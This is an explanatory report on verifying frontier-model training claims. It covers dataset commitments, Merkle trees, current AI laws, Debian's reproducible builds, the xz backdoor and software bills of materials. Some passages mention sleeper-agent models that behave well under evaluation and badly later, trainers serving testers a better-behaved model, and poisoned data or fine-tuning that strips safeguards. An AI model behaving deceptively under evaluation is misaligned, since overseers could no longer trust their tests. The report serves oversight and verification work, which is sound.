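# Can frontier model training be made reproducible enough to verify safety claims?

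## What do developers claim about training, and what would an outsider need to check it?

Training turns a large collection of text and other data into an AI model. It is reproducible when someone can repeat it from the same starting point, on the same data, and end up with the same model. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) say publicly which data they left out, what they did to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and that the model on sale is the one that went through safety testing. Outsiders mostly have to trust these statements, so whether the largest training runs can be made reproducible has become a question for policy as well as engineering.

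The trainer is the organisation that trains a model and makes claims about how it did so, and the verifier is anyone outside that organisation who checks those claims. Few dispute that the verifier's position is currently weak. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, observed that a trainer could present a false or partial training set without anyone being able to tell. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, wrote in June 2026 that no technical means of checking claims about a training run yet exists. Both groups are promoting a remedy, so they have some interest in the problem looking serious. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who examined more than twenty possible mechanisms in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also call the field nascent.

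### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and one saved copy of them takes up about 810 gigabytes. At the outset the weights hold random values and the model produces gibberish. Training improves them a little at a time. In a single training step the processors run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its predictions fall from the right answers, work out for every weight which direction of change would shrink that error, and move every weight slightly in that direction. In the simplest version,

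w_{t+1} = w_t − η g_t

where w_t stands for all the weights after step t, g_t for the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Frontier trainers use a more elaborate rule. Their optimizers, the programs that apply the update, also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so each step depends on a history as well as on the current weights.

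A training run also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and the order of the data. A generator produces them from a single number, the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Continuing a run exactly from the middle therefore requires the weights, the optimizer's values, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Together these make up the training state, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of it at one step. Developers save checkpoints anyway, because some processors will fail in a run on 16,384 of them, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Checkpoints are the natural places for a verifier to begin a replay, which means re-running some steps and comparing the result with the record. By default, the same checkpoint, data and seed do not guarantee the same result, because the order in which processors add up numbers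 can vary from one run to the next.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, over trillions of tokens. This stage still uses the most training compute, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers written by people or other models, using the same arithmetic as pretraining but far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text or actions, known as rollouts, which a human rater, a second model or an automatic test scores. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety fine-tuning, which is meant to make a model refuse, behave or decide in intended ways, mostly happens in these later stages.

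Reinforcement learning data is harder to verify than pretraining data. The trainer can finalize a pretraining dataset before the run begins, but rollouts do not exist until the partly trained model produces them, so they have to be recorded during the run.

At release, the developer combines the finished weights with other components, such as standing instructions that users do not see and filters on inputs and outputs, and serves the result over the internet. The developer may also compress the weights to save money, or replace them a month later.

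### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

Most proposals for checking these claims rely on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. An 810-gigabyte file also produces 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

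A trainer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today and show the dataset to an auditor next year, who can recompute the hash to confirm that the data hasn't changed. A hash used this way is called a commitment, because it fixes the data without revealing it. However, an outsider can still confirm a guess about the data by hashing the guess. If the file holds only "yes" or "no", for example, hashing both words shows which one it contains. Trainers can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it.

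A single hash over a whole dataset is clumsy, because the auditor needs the entire dataset to check it. Merkle trees solve this. Suppose a training set has four documents, A, B, C and D. The trainer hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again until one value remains (H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to"):

h_AB = H(h_A ∥ h_B)

h_CD = H(h_C ∥ h_D)

root = H(h_AB ∥ h_CD)

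The trainer publishes only the root. If an auditor later asks to see document C, the trainer hands over C, h_D and h_AB. The auditor hashes C, appends h_D and hashes the result, then puts h_AB in front and hashes once more. The final hash should match the published root. Documents A, B and D stay private. For a billion documents, the auditor needs only about thirty hashes besides the document itself, less than a kilobyte in total.

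Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have a trainer publish one commitment of this kind before training starts:

h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(w_0) )

Here arch_spec is a machine-readable description of the model's design and of what one training step does, and w_0 is the set of starting weights. If the trainer later swapped the dataset or the recipe, the hash would no longer match.

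A Merkle tree can prove with little computation that a document is in the dataset, but proving that a whole category of documents is absent takes much more work, because a person or program has to check every document. A commitment also doesn't prove that the trainer used the committed dataset, since they could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on a different one.

### Three claims a trainer might make

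A developer might first make a claim about its training data, such as "We removed every document that describes how to make a nerve agent before pretraining began." To check this, a verifier needs a complete list of the data used in the run, a definition of the forbidden category that a program or a person can apply, an estimate of how often that program or person errs, and evidence that the run used only the listed data. Verifying "every" is hard because even a tiny fraction of the data can be a lot of text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 150 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 books. Baker and colleagues say their methods could in principle verify a rule that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a trainer could break the stricter rule using too little computing for these methods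 to detect.

A claim about safety fine-tuning might read: "We trained the model to follow our published safety policy, first on examples that specialists had reviewed and then by reinforcement learning against a grader that penalises violations." To check this, a verifier needs the checkpoint where the fine-tuning began, the examples, the grader, the rollouts and their scores, and some assurance that no further training came afterwards. Aguirre and Millet point out that such a record may be wrong even if no one meant to deceive. Frontier training is partly experimental, and under competitive pressure trainers have reasons to under-report how many unplanned changes they made to get a working product.

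The third claim concerns model identity, meaning which exact weights and surrounding software produced an answer. A developer might say, "The model we serve is the model that outside evaluators tested in October." To check this, a verifier needs the hash of the tested weights and a way to link the answers customers receive to that hash. Aguirre and Millet note that an auditor might properly certify one model while the company deploys another, and users could not tell. The other two claims depend on this one, because even a flawless training record is of little use to a customer whose questions go to different weights.

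Testing a finished model is cheaper than verifying how it was trained, and it bears more directly on what people care about, which is how the model behaves. But Baker and colleagues give several reasons why tests of public products fall short. Such tests miss models that a trainer uses only internally. A dishonest trainer might also recognise the testers by their prompts or network addresses and give them a better-behaved model, though Baker and colleagues concede that recognising a test may be hard. And if a model helps with an attack, a verifier may want to know whether somebody trained its safeguards away or whether the intended safeguards were never good enough, because the two call for different responses. Aguirre and Millet add the case of "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to behave well under evaluation and badly later. These are good reasons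 to want training records as well as tests, but not to replace tests with records.

### Four verifiers

How much proof a verifier needs depends on what it can see, and on how hard the trainer might try to deceive it.

A customer sees the least, only what the trainer publishes and the answers they receive. The main risk is substitution, in which the trainer, or a cloud company that resells the model, sends some questions to a cheaper or newer version than the one in the safety report. The motive would usually be to save money rather than to hide a danger, but either way the customer would struggle to detect it, because a handful of answers is poor evidence of which weights produced them.

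Independent auditors work under contract and are typically paid by the developer they audit. They can expect documents, staff interviews and perhaps supervised access to logs and checkpoints. Because the developer chooses what to hand over, auditors cannot expect to know what is missing. Forged documents are less of a concern than a selective record that omits an abandoned run or an extra week of fine-tuning that nobody wrote up. Auditors who want to be hired again also have an incentive not to look too hard, which is a reason to use methods whose results others can recheck.

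A regulator can compel answers and punish false ones, and employees can tell it what they know. It does not need to be certain in every case, as long as the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what a developer would gain by lying. It typically has to catch convenient understatements, such as a compute figure just below a legal threshold.

The treaty partner, a state that checks whether a rival state is keeping an agreement, has the hardest task of the four. It has to assume that the trainer and the trainer's government are working together, that they have capable intelligence services, that the chips themselves may contain hidden functions, and that some data centres may not appear on any list. Baker and colleagues divide the work as follows. The state being checked would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for, including the weights, the data and the training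 code. The other side would then have to establish that

- the declared training and use really happened as declared;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires;
- the known clusters did no other large-scale work;
- no hidden clusters exist.

A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely, so the arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a replay would expose a false training record 95% of the time, but inspectors would find a secret data centre only 20% of the time, a careful cheat would use the secret data centre and be caught about 20% of the time. Reproducible training directly affects only the first item in the list.

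The treaty partner also needs the most evidence from the party with the strongest reasons to withhold it. Baker and colleagues propose to address this with computers that both sides have inspected and secured, which could take in a great deal of information but release only a little, such as a "pass" or a "fail". They would add six largely independent layers of checking: security features within chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. They think the human layers could start with fairly little preparation, but that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical ones until much more research is done. Their analysis rests on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has yet tried such a regime.

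### What the law requires now

Present law serves the regulator and, lately, the auditor. It asks for a good deal of disclosure and very little technical proof.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk, and comes under extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). This threshold was still in force in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report, and it relies on self-reporting. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Both inputs came from Meta. Anyone can count the weights because Meta released them, but outsiders have only Meta's report of the token count. For a closed model, they can check neither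 figure. The United States had a similar threshold, at 10^26 operations, in an executive order that the government revoked in 2025.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also finds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so for now the state relies more on companies' disclosures than on verification.

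New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Published estimates put the cost of a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B at between $60 million and $120 million. The maximum first fine is around one per cent of that cost, so a regulator could hardly rely on it alone to deter a false statement.

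Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. It otherwise closely follows the California and New York template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

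What the auditors will audit matters a great deal here. FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, written shortly before the signing, explains that they verify compliance with the trainer's own safety framework. That framework has to address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and the trainer's internal use of its models, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill. Where a trainer has written a claim about its data or its fine-tuning into the framework, an auditor may have to look into it. Where the trainer has not, the claim probably stays outside the audit. (Separate laws require some disclosure of training data, but a disclosure is again a statement by the trainer.)

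At the federal level, outside assessment is so far only a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord under which an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

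Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to turn such promises into law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for federal legislation. Government agencies or testers they license would have to test frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. This may be the most useful part of the plan for checking claims about training, because someone who works among the engineers has a fair chance of hearing about a run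 that was left out of the records, which no hash would reveal. But the evaluator's report would still be testimony, and a customer or a foreign government would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

The proposal is not close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats, who want to act on AI, take control of both houses of Congress in January. Federal legislation could also displace state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would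 suspend them for three years. If Congress passed something like either draft before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place.

### Five tests for any method

None of these rules specifies how an auditor, evaluator or treaty inspector should verify a training claim. Any method for doing so has to pass five tests.

To check a claim about training, an outsider needs the trainer to commit to a record of the run before the trainer knows which parts a verifier will ask about. Otherwise, the trainer could alter the record afterwards. The outsider also needs evidence from outside the trainer's control that the recorded events took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the evidence can invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened, so they would have an independent device record the traffic between machines during the run.

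The method must also cover the whole run, from the starting weights to the weights that customers use. Gaps at the end are the most dangerous, because a little fine-tuning can undo safeguards using a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining takes. A method that accounts for 99% of the processor time could miss it.

Verification must protect secrets. A frontier company's business depends on its weights, data and training methods, training data may contain personal information, and a government may treat all of it as a national security matter. A trainer asked to hand these over will refuse, or fight the demand if the law compels it. The verifier must also keep its test questions secret, since a trainer that knows them in advance can prepare for them.

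No one will use the method if it costs too much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set the limit at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, and estimate that their design, which they have not built, would add between $2 million and $10 million to a $100 million run. They cite an estimate that existing zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, the same run would cost about $50 trillion.

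The last test is whether the method verifies the safety claim itself, and a method can fail it after passing all the others. A replay that matches to the last bit establishes that certain data and code produced certain weights, but not that those weights are safe. Baker and colleagues write of their own proposals that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis of whether it achieves the policy's purpose. For example, a developer might prove that no document on nerve agents entered the training set, and the model might still work out the chemistry from ordinary textbooks.

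## How did software come to be rebuilt bit for bit, and does the method carry over?

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Most people who use free software install binaries that somebody else compiled, so the published source doesn't show them what they are running. An intruder on the compiling machine could add instructions to the binary, and nobody reading the source would see them. A customer who reads a developer's account of how it trained a model is in much the same position, except that the customer usually can't see the data or code either.

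### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a program can contain a backdoor even when its source and its compiler's source are both clean. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor he had built into a compiler. He first changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change. But the compiler was also used to compile itself, so he added a second change that inserted both changes into every new copy of the compiler. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program.

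The trick needs little code. Cox obtained the original from Thompson and reports in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) that it is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. A group of Thompson's colleagues had installed the corrupt compiler in the 1970s and noticed something odd only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

Rebuilding a program does not expose this attack if everyone rebuilds it with the same corrupt compiler. David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, from an idea of Henry Spencer's, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved formally. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s_A is its published source, and T is a second compiler from somewhere else. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself,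 the check is

B_1 = c(s_A, T)

B_2 = c(s_A, B_1)

B_2 = A ?

B_1 and A will usually differ in their bytes because T and A translate code differently. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same source and behave the same way, so they must give identical output when they compile s_A. If A contains Thompson's trick, the copy of itself that it compiles from s_A will contain the trick too, but B_2 will not, so the two will not match. The test works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

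Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose. An attacker would now also have to corrupt T, which the defender can choose after the attack has happened. Wheeler explains on his web page about the dissertation that a pass means people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, though the compiler may still be harmful.

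### How a rebuild works

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same binary, bit for bit. The practice has been most ambitious at Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from about 42,000 source packages. A check on one Debian package goes like this:

1. Debian publishes the source of the package, with a version number.
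2. Debian's own server compiles it and saves a .buildinfo file, which records the environment, including the exact version of every tool and library that the server used.
3. A stranger with a separate computer downloads the source and the .buildinfo file, installs those exact versions, and compiles the package again.
4. The stranger compares the hash of the new binary with the hash of the one that Debian distributes.
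5. If the hashes differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both binaries and shows where they part ways, so that a person can look for the cause.

When two builds of the same source code differ, the cause is nearly always mundane. Holger Levsen has worked on the problem since 2014, and the slides from his May 2026 talk (Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*) list "timestamps" six times before any other cause.

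| Cause | What goes wrong | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into the binary | Take a fixed date from the source, which many tools read from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | Different machines list the files in a folder in a different order | Sort the files first |
| Build paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Build in the same folder, or strip the path out |
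| Parallelism | Several processes write their results in whatever order they finish | Collect the results and write them in a fixed order |
| Random identifiers | A tool makes up a new identifier for each build | Fix the seed, or compute the identifier from the contents |

Differences like these rarely change what the program does, but an auditor can't know that without checking them, and a real backdoor could be among them. Parallelism has the closest counterpart in training, where the order in which processors add numbers affects the result.

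Sometimes a build can't be reproduced because it depends on an input that nobody declared. Lamb (2026) writes in *2026-05*, a draft of the Reproducible Builds project's monthly report, that one volunteer could not reproduce the text-search program grep, although another rebuilder had. The build fetched translations from a remote site, so its result depended on the day it ran.

### Debian's road to a rule

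Debian's volunteers began the work in 2013. They set up machines that built every package twice under deliberately different conditions, and sent fixes to the maintainers of programs that failed. By the 2017 release, 93.2% of packages passed this test, and Debian's policy said that packages *should* be reproducible. By 2023, 96.9% passed.

These tests never checked the files people install. A package might build identically twice on a test machine while the copy on Debian's download server contained something else. Lamb points out that only rebuilding the distributed files can reveal whether somebody has compromised the build server. Debian's volunteers started doing this in 2024.

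On 10 May 2026, Paul Gevers announced in Debian's *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, the team had set its software to block two kinds of package from the testing branch, where Debian prepares its next release: new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Levsen's figures from that day show 97.2% of packages reproducing on amd64, the usual processor type for PCs, with 512 source packages still failing. On IBM's POWER processors the rate was 91.1%. For packages that do not depend on the processor type, It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reported 23,731 that reproduced and 414 that did not.

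The rule is less strict than the announcement suggests. In a follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) explained that packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now and that maintainers can request exceptions. The release is due in 2027, according to BornHack's *reproduce.debian.net*. In a message the next day, *bits from the release team (Debian)*, Levsen (2026) expected it to take "a few more years" before every package reproduces on all eight processor types.

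This took thirteen years partly because a good deal of technical work had to come before the last stretch to 100%. Levsen calls that last stretch "a political decision and nothing technical", which seems right. The project fixed 4,347 bugs, mostly in software that Debian packages but doesn't develop, so volunteers had to persuade outside developers one by one to accept changes with no visible benefit to users. New software also kept introducing new timestamps. A ban in 2017 would have affected about 1,500 packages, a lot to ask of volunteers trying to get a release out.

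Where nobody has put in this work, few builds are reproducible. Solarin examined 2,000 software projects that use Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and found that only 2.7% of those that could be built were reproducible without changes, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Dietrich and colleagues used two automatic tools to rebuild Python packages, which most AI software depends on, and compared the results with the published files. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched exactly, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026). They then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show are harmless, which let them accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used the same source.

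### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logging in to a remote machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had planted the backdoor over three years, and it let an attacker run commands on any affected machine that accepted remote logins (Malka 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). The bad versions had briefly reached Debian and Fedora, another large distribution (Optimized by Otto, *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*).

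The malicious code was in the xz source archive that distributions downloaded, and Jia Tan had the authority to publish xz releases. No build server had been compromised. Anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from that archive would have got the same backdoor and matching hashes, so the check would have passed. Levsen says that, in general, insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

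Malka argues that a differently designed check could have caught this attack. Part of the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository where xz's developers worked, so building xz once from each and comparing the binaries would have revealed the difference. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) explains that people missed it by eye because release archives commonly contain many generated files that the repository lacks. Malka's check is worth having, but it would only have made the attack harder. If Jia Tan had put everything into the repository, where most of the malicious material was already disguised as test data, the two builds would have matched.

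Training has the same weakness. If an insider adds a few hundred poisoned documents to the training set before the trainer commits to it, a perfect replay will reproduce the poisoned model.

### Does training meet the same conditions?

Debian's method worked because rebuilding was cheap, the inputs were public, several people rebuilt the software independently, and someone could read the source code once the binaries matched. Frontier training falls well short on all four conditions, though to different degrees.

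Repeating a large training run costs far more than rebuilding Debian. Levsen (2025), in *Workshop to setup rebuilderd and rebuilderd-worker on your hardware*, told volunteers that they could check Debian with one or two modern computers and 300 gigabytes to a terabyte of disk space. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would nearly fill a terabyte disk. Debian has five or six such rebuilders. At the published estimates of $60 million to $120 million a run, five full repeats of training on Llama's scale would cost $300 million to $600 million.

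Volunteers could also fix Debian's bugs because each rebuild took little time and computing power. They found a difference, changed something, and tried again, thousands of times. Nobody can debug an entire frontier training run this way. A trainer can test short stretches, but these tests may miss some causes of difference, such as a processor that fails in the seventh week.

Anyone can copy the inputs to Debian, but they still get lost. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible when it published them. According to the project's July report, Nanni and colleagues later tried to rebuild them, and 17% would no longer build, mostly because some component had disappeared from the internet. Of those that did build, 94% still matched exactly. A frontier developer keeps its training data secret, so it would have to store every document itself for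 years in case of an audit.

In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. An attacker would have to corrupt several of them at once. But few organisations other than rival labs and some governments have the machines to repeat a frontier training run, and a developer would be reluctant to give its data to any of them. A regulator could appoint one auditor, but then everyone else would have to trust that auditor.

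Variety is also harder to get in training. Wheeler's check is stronger the less T has in common with A. When developers used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building everything else, they got identical results on three operating systems with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three setups shared so much software. The equivalent for training would be to repeat the run on another company's chips, which at present would produce different weights even if the trainer were honest.

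More money would help least with the last condition, readable source. A programmer can open the source of a matching Debian package and see what the program does, but the "source" of a matching training run is some code and about 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 85,000 years to finish it. Programs can search the text for forbidden topics, which helps check a claim about what the trainer left out, but nobody can tell by reading a training set whether the resulting model will deceive its users.

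Training does have two advantages over software. Debian had to persuade thousands of developers, whereas one company controls a frontier run and can order its engineers to make it deterministic. A verifier can also replay a short stretch of training from a checkpoint, using far less compute than the whole run.

### Hatta's seven requirements

Masayuki Hatta, of Surugadai University in Japan, has made the fullest attempt to carry the practice over. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, begins with copyleft, the kind of software licence that lets people change and share a program provided they pass on its source under the same terms. Copyleft protected users, Hatta argues, because anyone could turn the source into the program. With AI models that link is broken, since even a developer who publishes the code, the data and the weights has not thereby enabled anyone to get the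 same weights again. Hatta would restore it with reproducible builds. The proposal is aimed at future systems that can improve themselves, but most of it applies to current models:

1. The trainer lists every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training data, the settings, the starting weights or seed, and the optimizer's values at each checkpoint.
2. The listed inputs give the same weights bit for bit. Where scale makes this infeasible, the trainer states how large a difference is acceptable and which statistical test decides.
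3. The trainer either discloses the exact hardware and sticks to it, or supplies software that removes the differences between types of hardware.
4. Independent bodies retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish hashes of the results.
5. If a system modifies itself, a signed log that nobody can rewrite records each checkpoint, each change to the code and each dataset the system produced.
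6. The system remains reproducible after every such change.
7. The cost stays bearable. Regulators would begin with small models and let outsiders rebuild only samples of a run.

Hatta concedes that nobody knows how to achieve the sixth and calls it a research target. How many of the others could a lab meet without publishing its weights or data?

A lab could list its inputs. Hatta wants the list to include the exact dataset, because a similar one will not produce identical weights, but the lab could show the list to an auditor and publish only a cryptographic commitment to it. The lab could also disclose its hardware, but some labs train on chips of their own design, as Google does, and an outside rebuilder could rent Google's chips only from Google.

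Whether a lab can repeat training bit for bit depends mainly on how much speed it will give up. The fallback in Hatta's second requirement is more worrying. Honest runs of the same recipe can end with quite different weights, so the permitted difference would have to be wide, and enough undeclared fine-tuning to undo a model's safeguards might fit within it. Dietrich and colleagues could check each difference between Python packages and show that it was harmless, but nobody can do that with billions of slightly different weights.

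In a message that the Reproducible Builds project quoted in July, Colin Winter observed that the record-keeping rule in the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs but does not require that outsiders be able to verify that the logs are unaltered. Hatta's signed log would let outsiders verify that, but it would not show that the lab had logged everything.

The fourth requirement is the obstacle for a closed lab. Hatta imagines public services, perhaps run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, or by the industry consortium MLCommons, which would retrain models that their developers describe as open source. These services could not retrain a model without access to its data. The lab would have to admit the rebuilder to its own premises or a secured facility, and the public would get one auditor's signed statement instead of a result that outsiders can repeat. That is still much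 better than the lab's own word, especially if the auditor picks which parts of the run to repeat after the lab has committed to the record. Hatta accepts such sampling because most organisations could not afford to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full at 2026 prices. For a closed lab, sampling is also the only version of the proposal with much chance of adoption, because it exposes the least data.

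## What have software bills of materials achieved, and what can one for AI show?

Nobody can rebuild a program without knowing what went into it. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of a program's components in a form that other programs can read. An SBOM for deepface, a face-recognition package, includes an entry that begins like this, in an example from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*:

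    name: facenet-pytorch
    version: 2.5.3
    purl: pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3

The third line, a package URL, identifies the component and where it came from, here PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. A full SBOM has an entry for every component and records which components depend on which, so it can be long. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) found that popular JavaScript projects had an average of 1,143 dependencies.

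People mostly use SBOMs to search for known flaws. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of business programs. Companies with accurate SBOMs could search them for Log4j, while others had to examine their programs one at a time.

Debian's .buildinfo files are also lists of components, but anyone can test one by rebuilding the package from it. Most SBOMs come with no such test, so the reader has to trust whoever wrote the list.

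### From a presidential order to a European law

In May 2021, an executive order by President Biden called for software bills of materials (SBOMs) in federal software purchasing. Two months later, a Commerce Department agency listed seven fields that every SBOM should include, among them each component's supplier, name and version.

The White House budget office, OMB, then asked for less. From September 2022 it required software producers to sign a statement attesting that they followed federal guidance on secure development, but it let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation requirement in memorandum M-26-05. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, quotes OMB's director, Russell Vought, as writing that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still require an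 SBOM by contract, and an SBOM for a cloud service must cover the live production environment. That condition would matter for AI because customers usually reach frontier models through a cloud service. A list of what the developer had tested in the laboratory would not satisfy it.

Meanwhile the technical guidance became more demanding. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies, most of them foreign, replaced the seven fields with 17. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which is voluntary, adds a hash of each component and a digital signature by the SBOM's author. It also extends coverage from top-level components, the minimum in 2021, to the components they contain. An author who leaves a field blank should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it.

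The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to keep an up-to-date SBOM for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU. The SBOM need only cover top-level components, and manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations about their preparations at the end of 2025 and received 334 responses. According to its report, *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), 78% had begun to adopt SBOMs, including 44% that were still running pilots or limited trials. Only 9% had a mature, automated process. The most common technical complaint was completeness, which 62% found quite or extremely difficult to achieve. About two-thirds of respondents came from organisations with more than 250 employees, and more than 80% from companies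 that the Act directly affects, so adoption across the whole software industry is probably lower.

### How accurate the lists are

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular projects, written mainly in C or C++, Java and Python. They did this in October 2024 and again a year later, which gave them 55,444 SBOMs. For each pair of tools they measured

agreement = packages on both lists / packages on the longer list

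If one tool lists 10 packages and another lists the same 10 plus 30 more, they agree on 25% of the packages. Average agreement was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. A year later it was slightly lower for all three groups.

The measure is strict because two entries must generally match in more than name. When Wang and colleagues accepted a matching name alone, agreement between one pair of tools on C and C++ packages rose from 2.7% to 76.2%, although most pairs improved far less. The tools also did badly against a list of 660 packages that the researchers compiled by hand from 100 Python projects. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages, and none got the licence right even a fifth of the time.

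Two SBOM tools gave different SHA-1 hashes for what appeared to be the same file in the same project, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of clear rules for naming files and reproducing hashes. A large model's weights are stored in many files, so an SBOM for a model would have to specify exactly which bytes its hash covers, and in what order.

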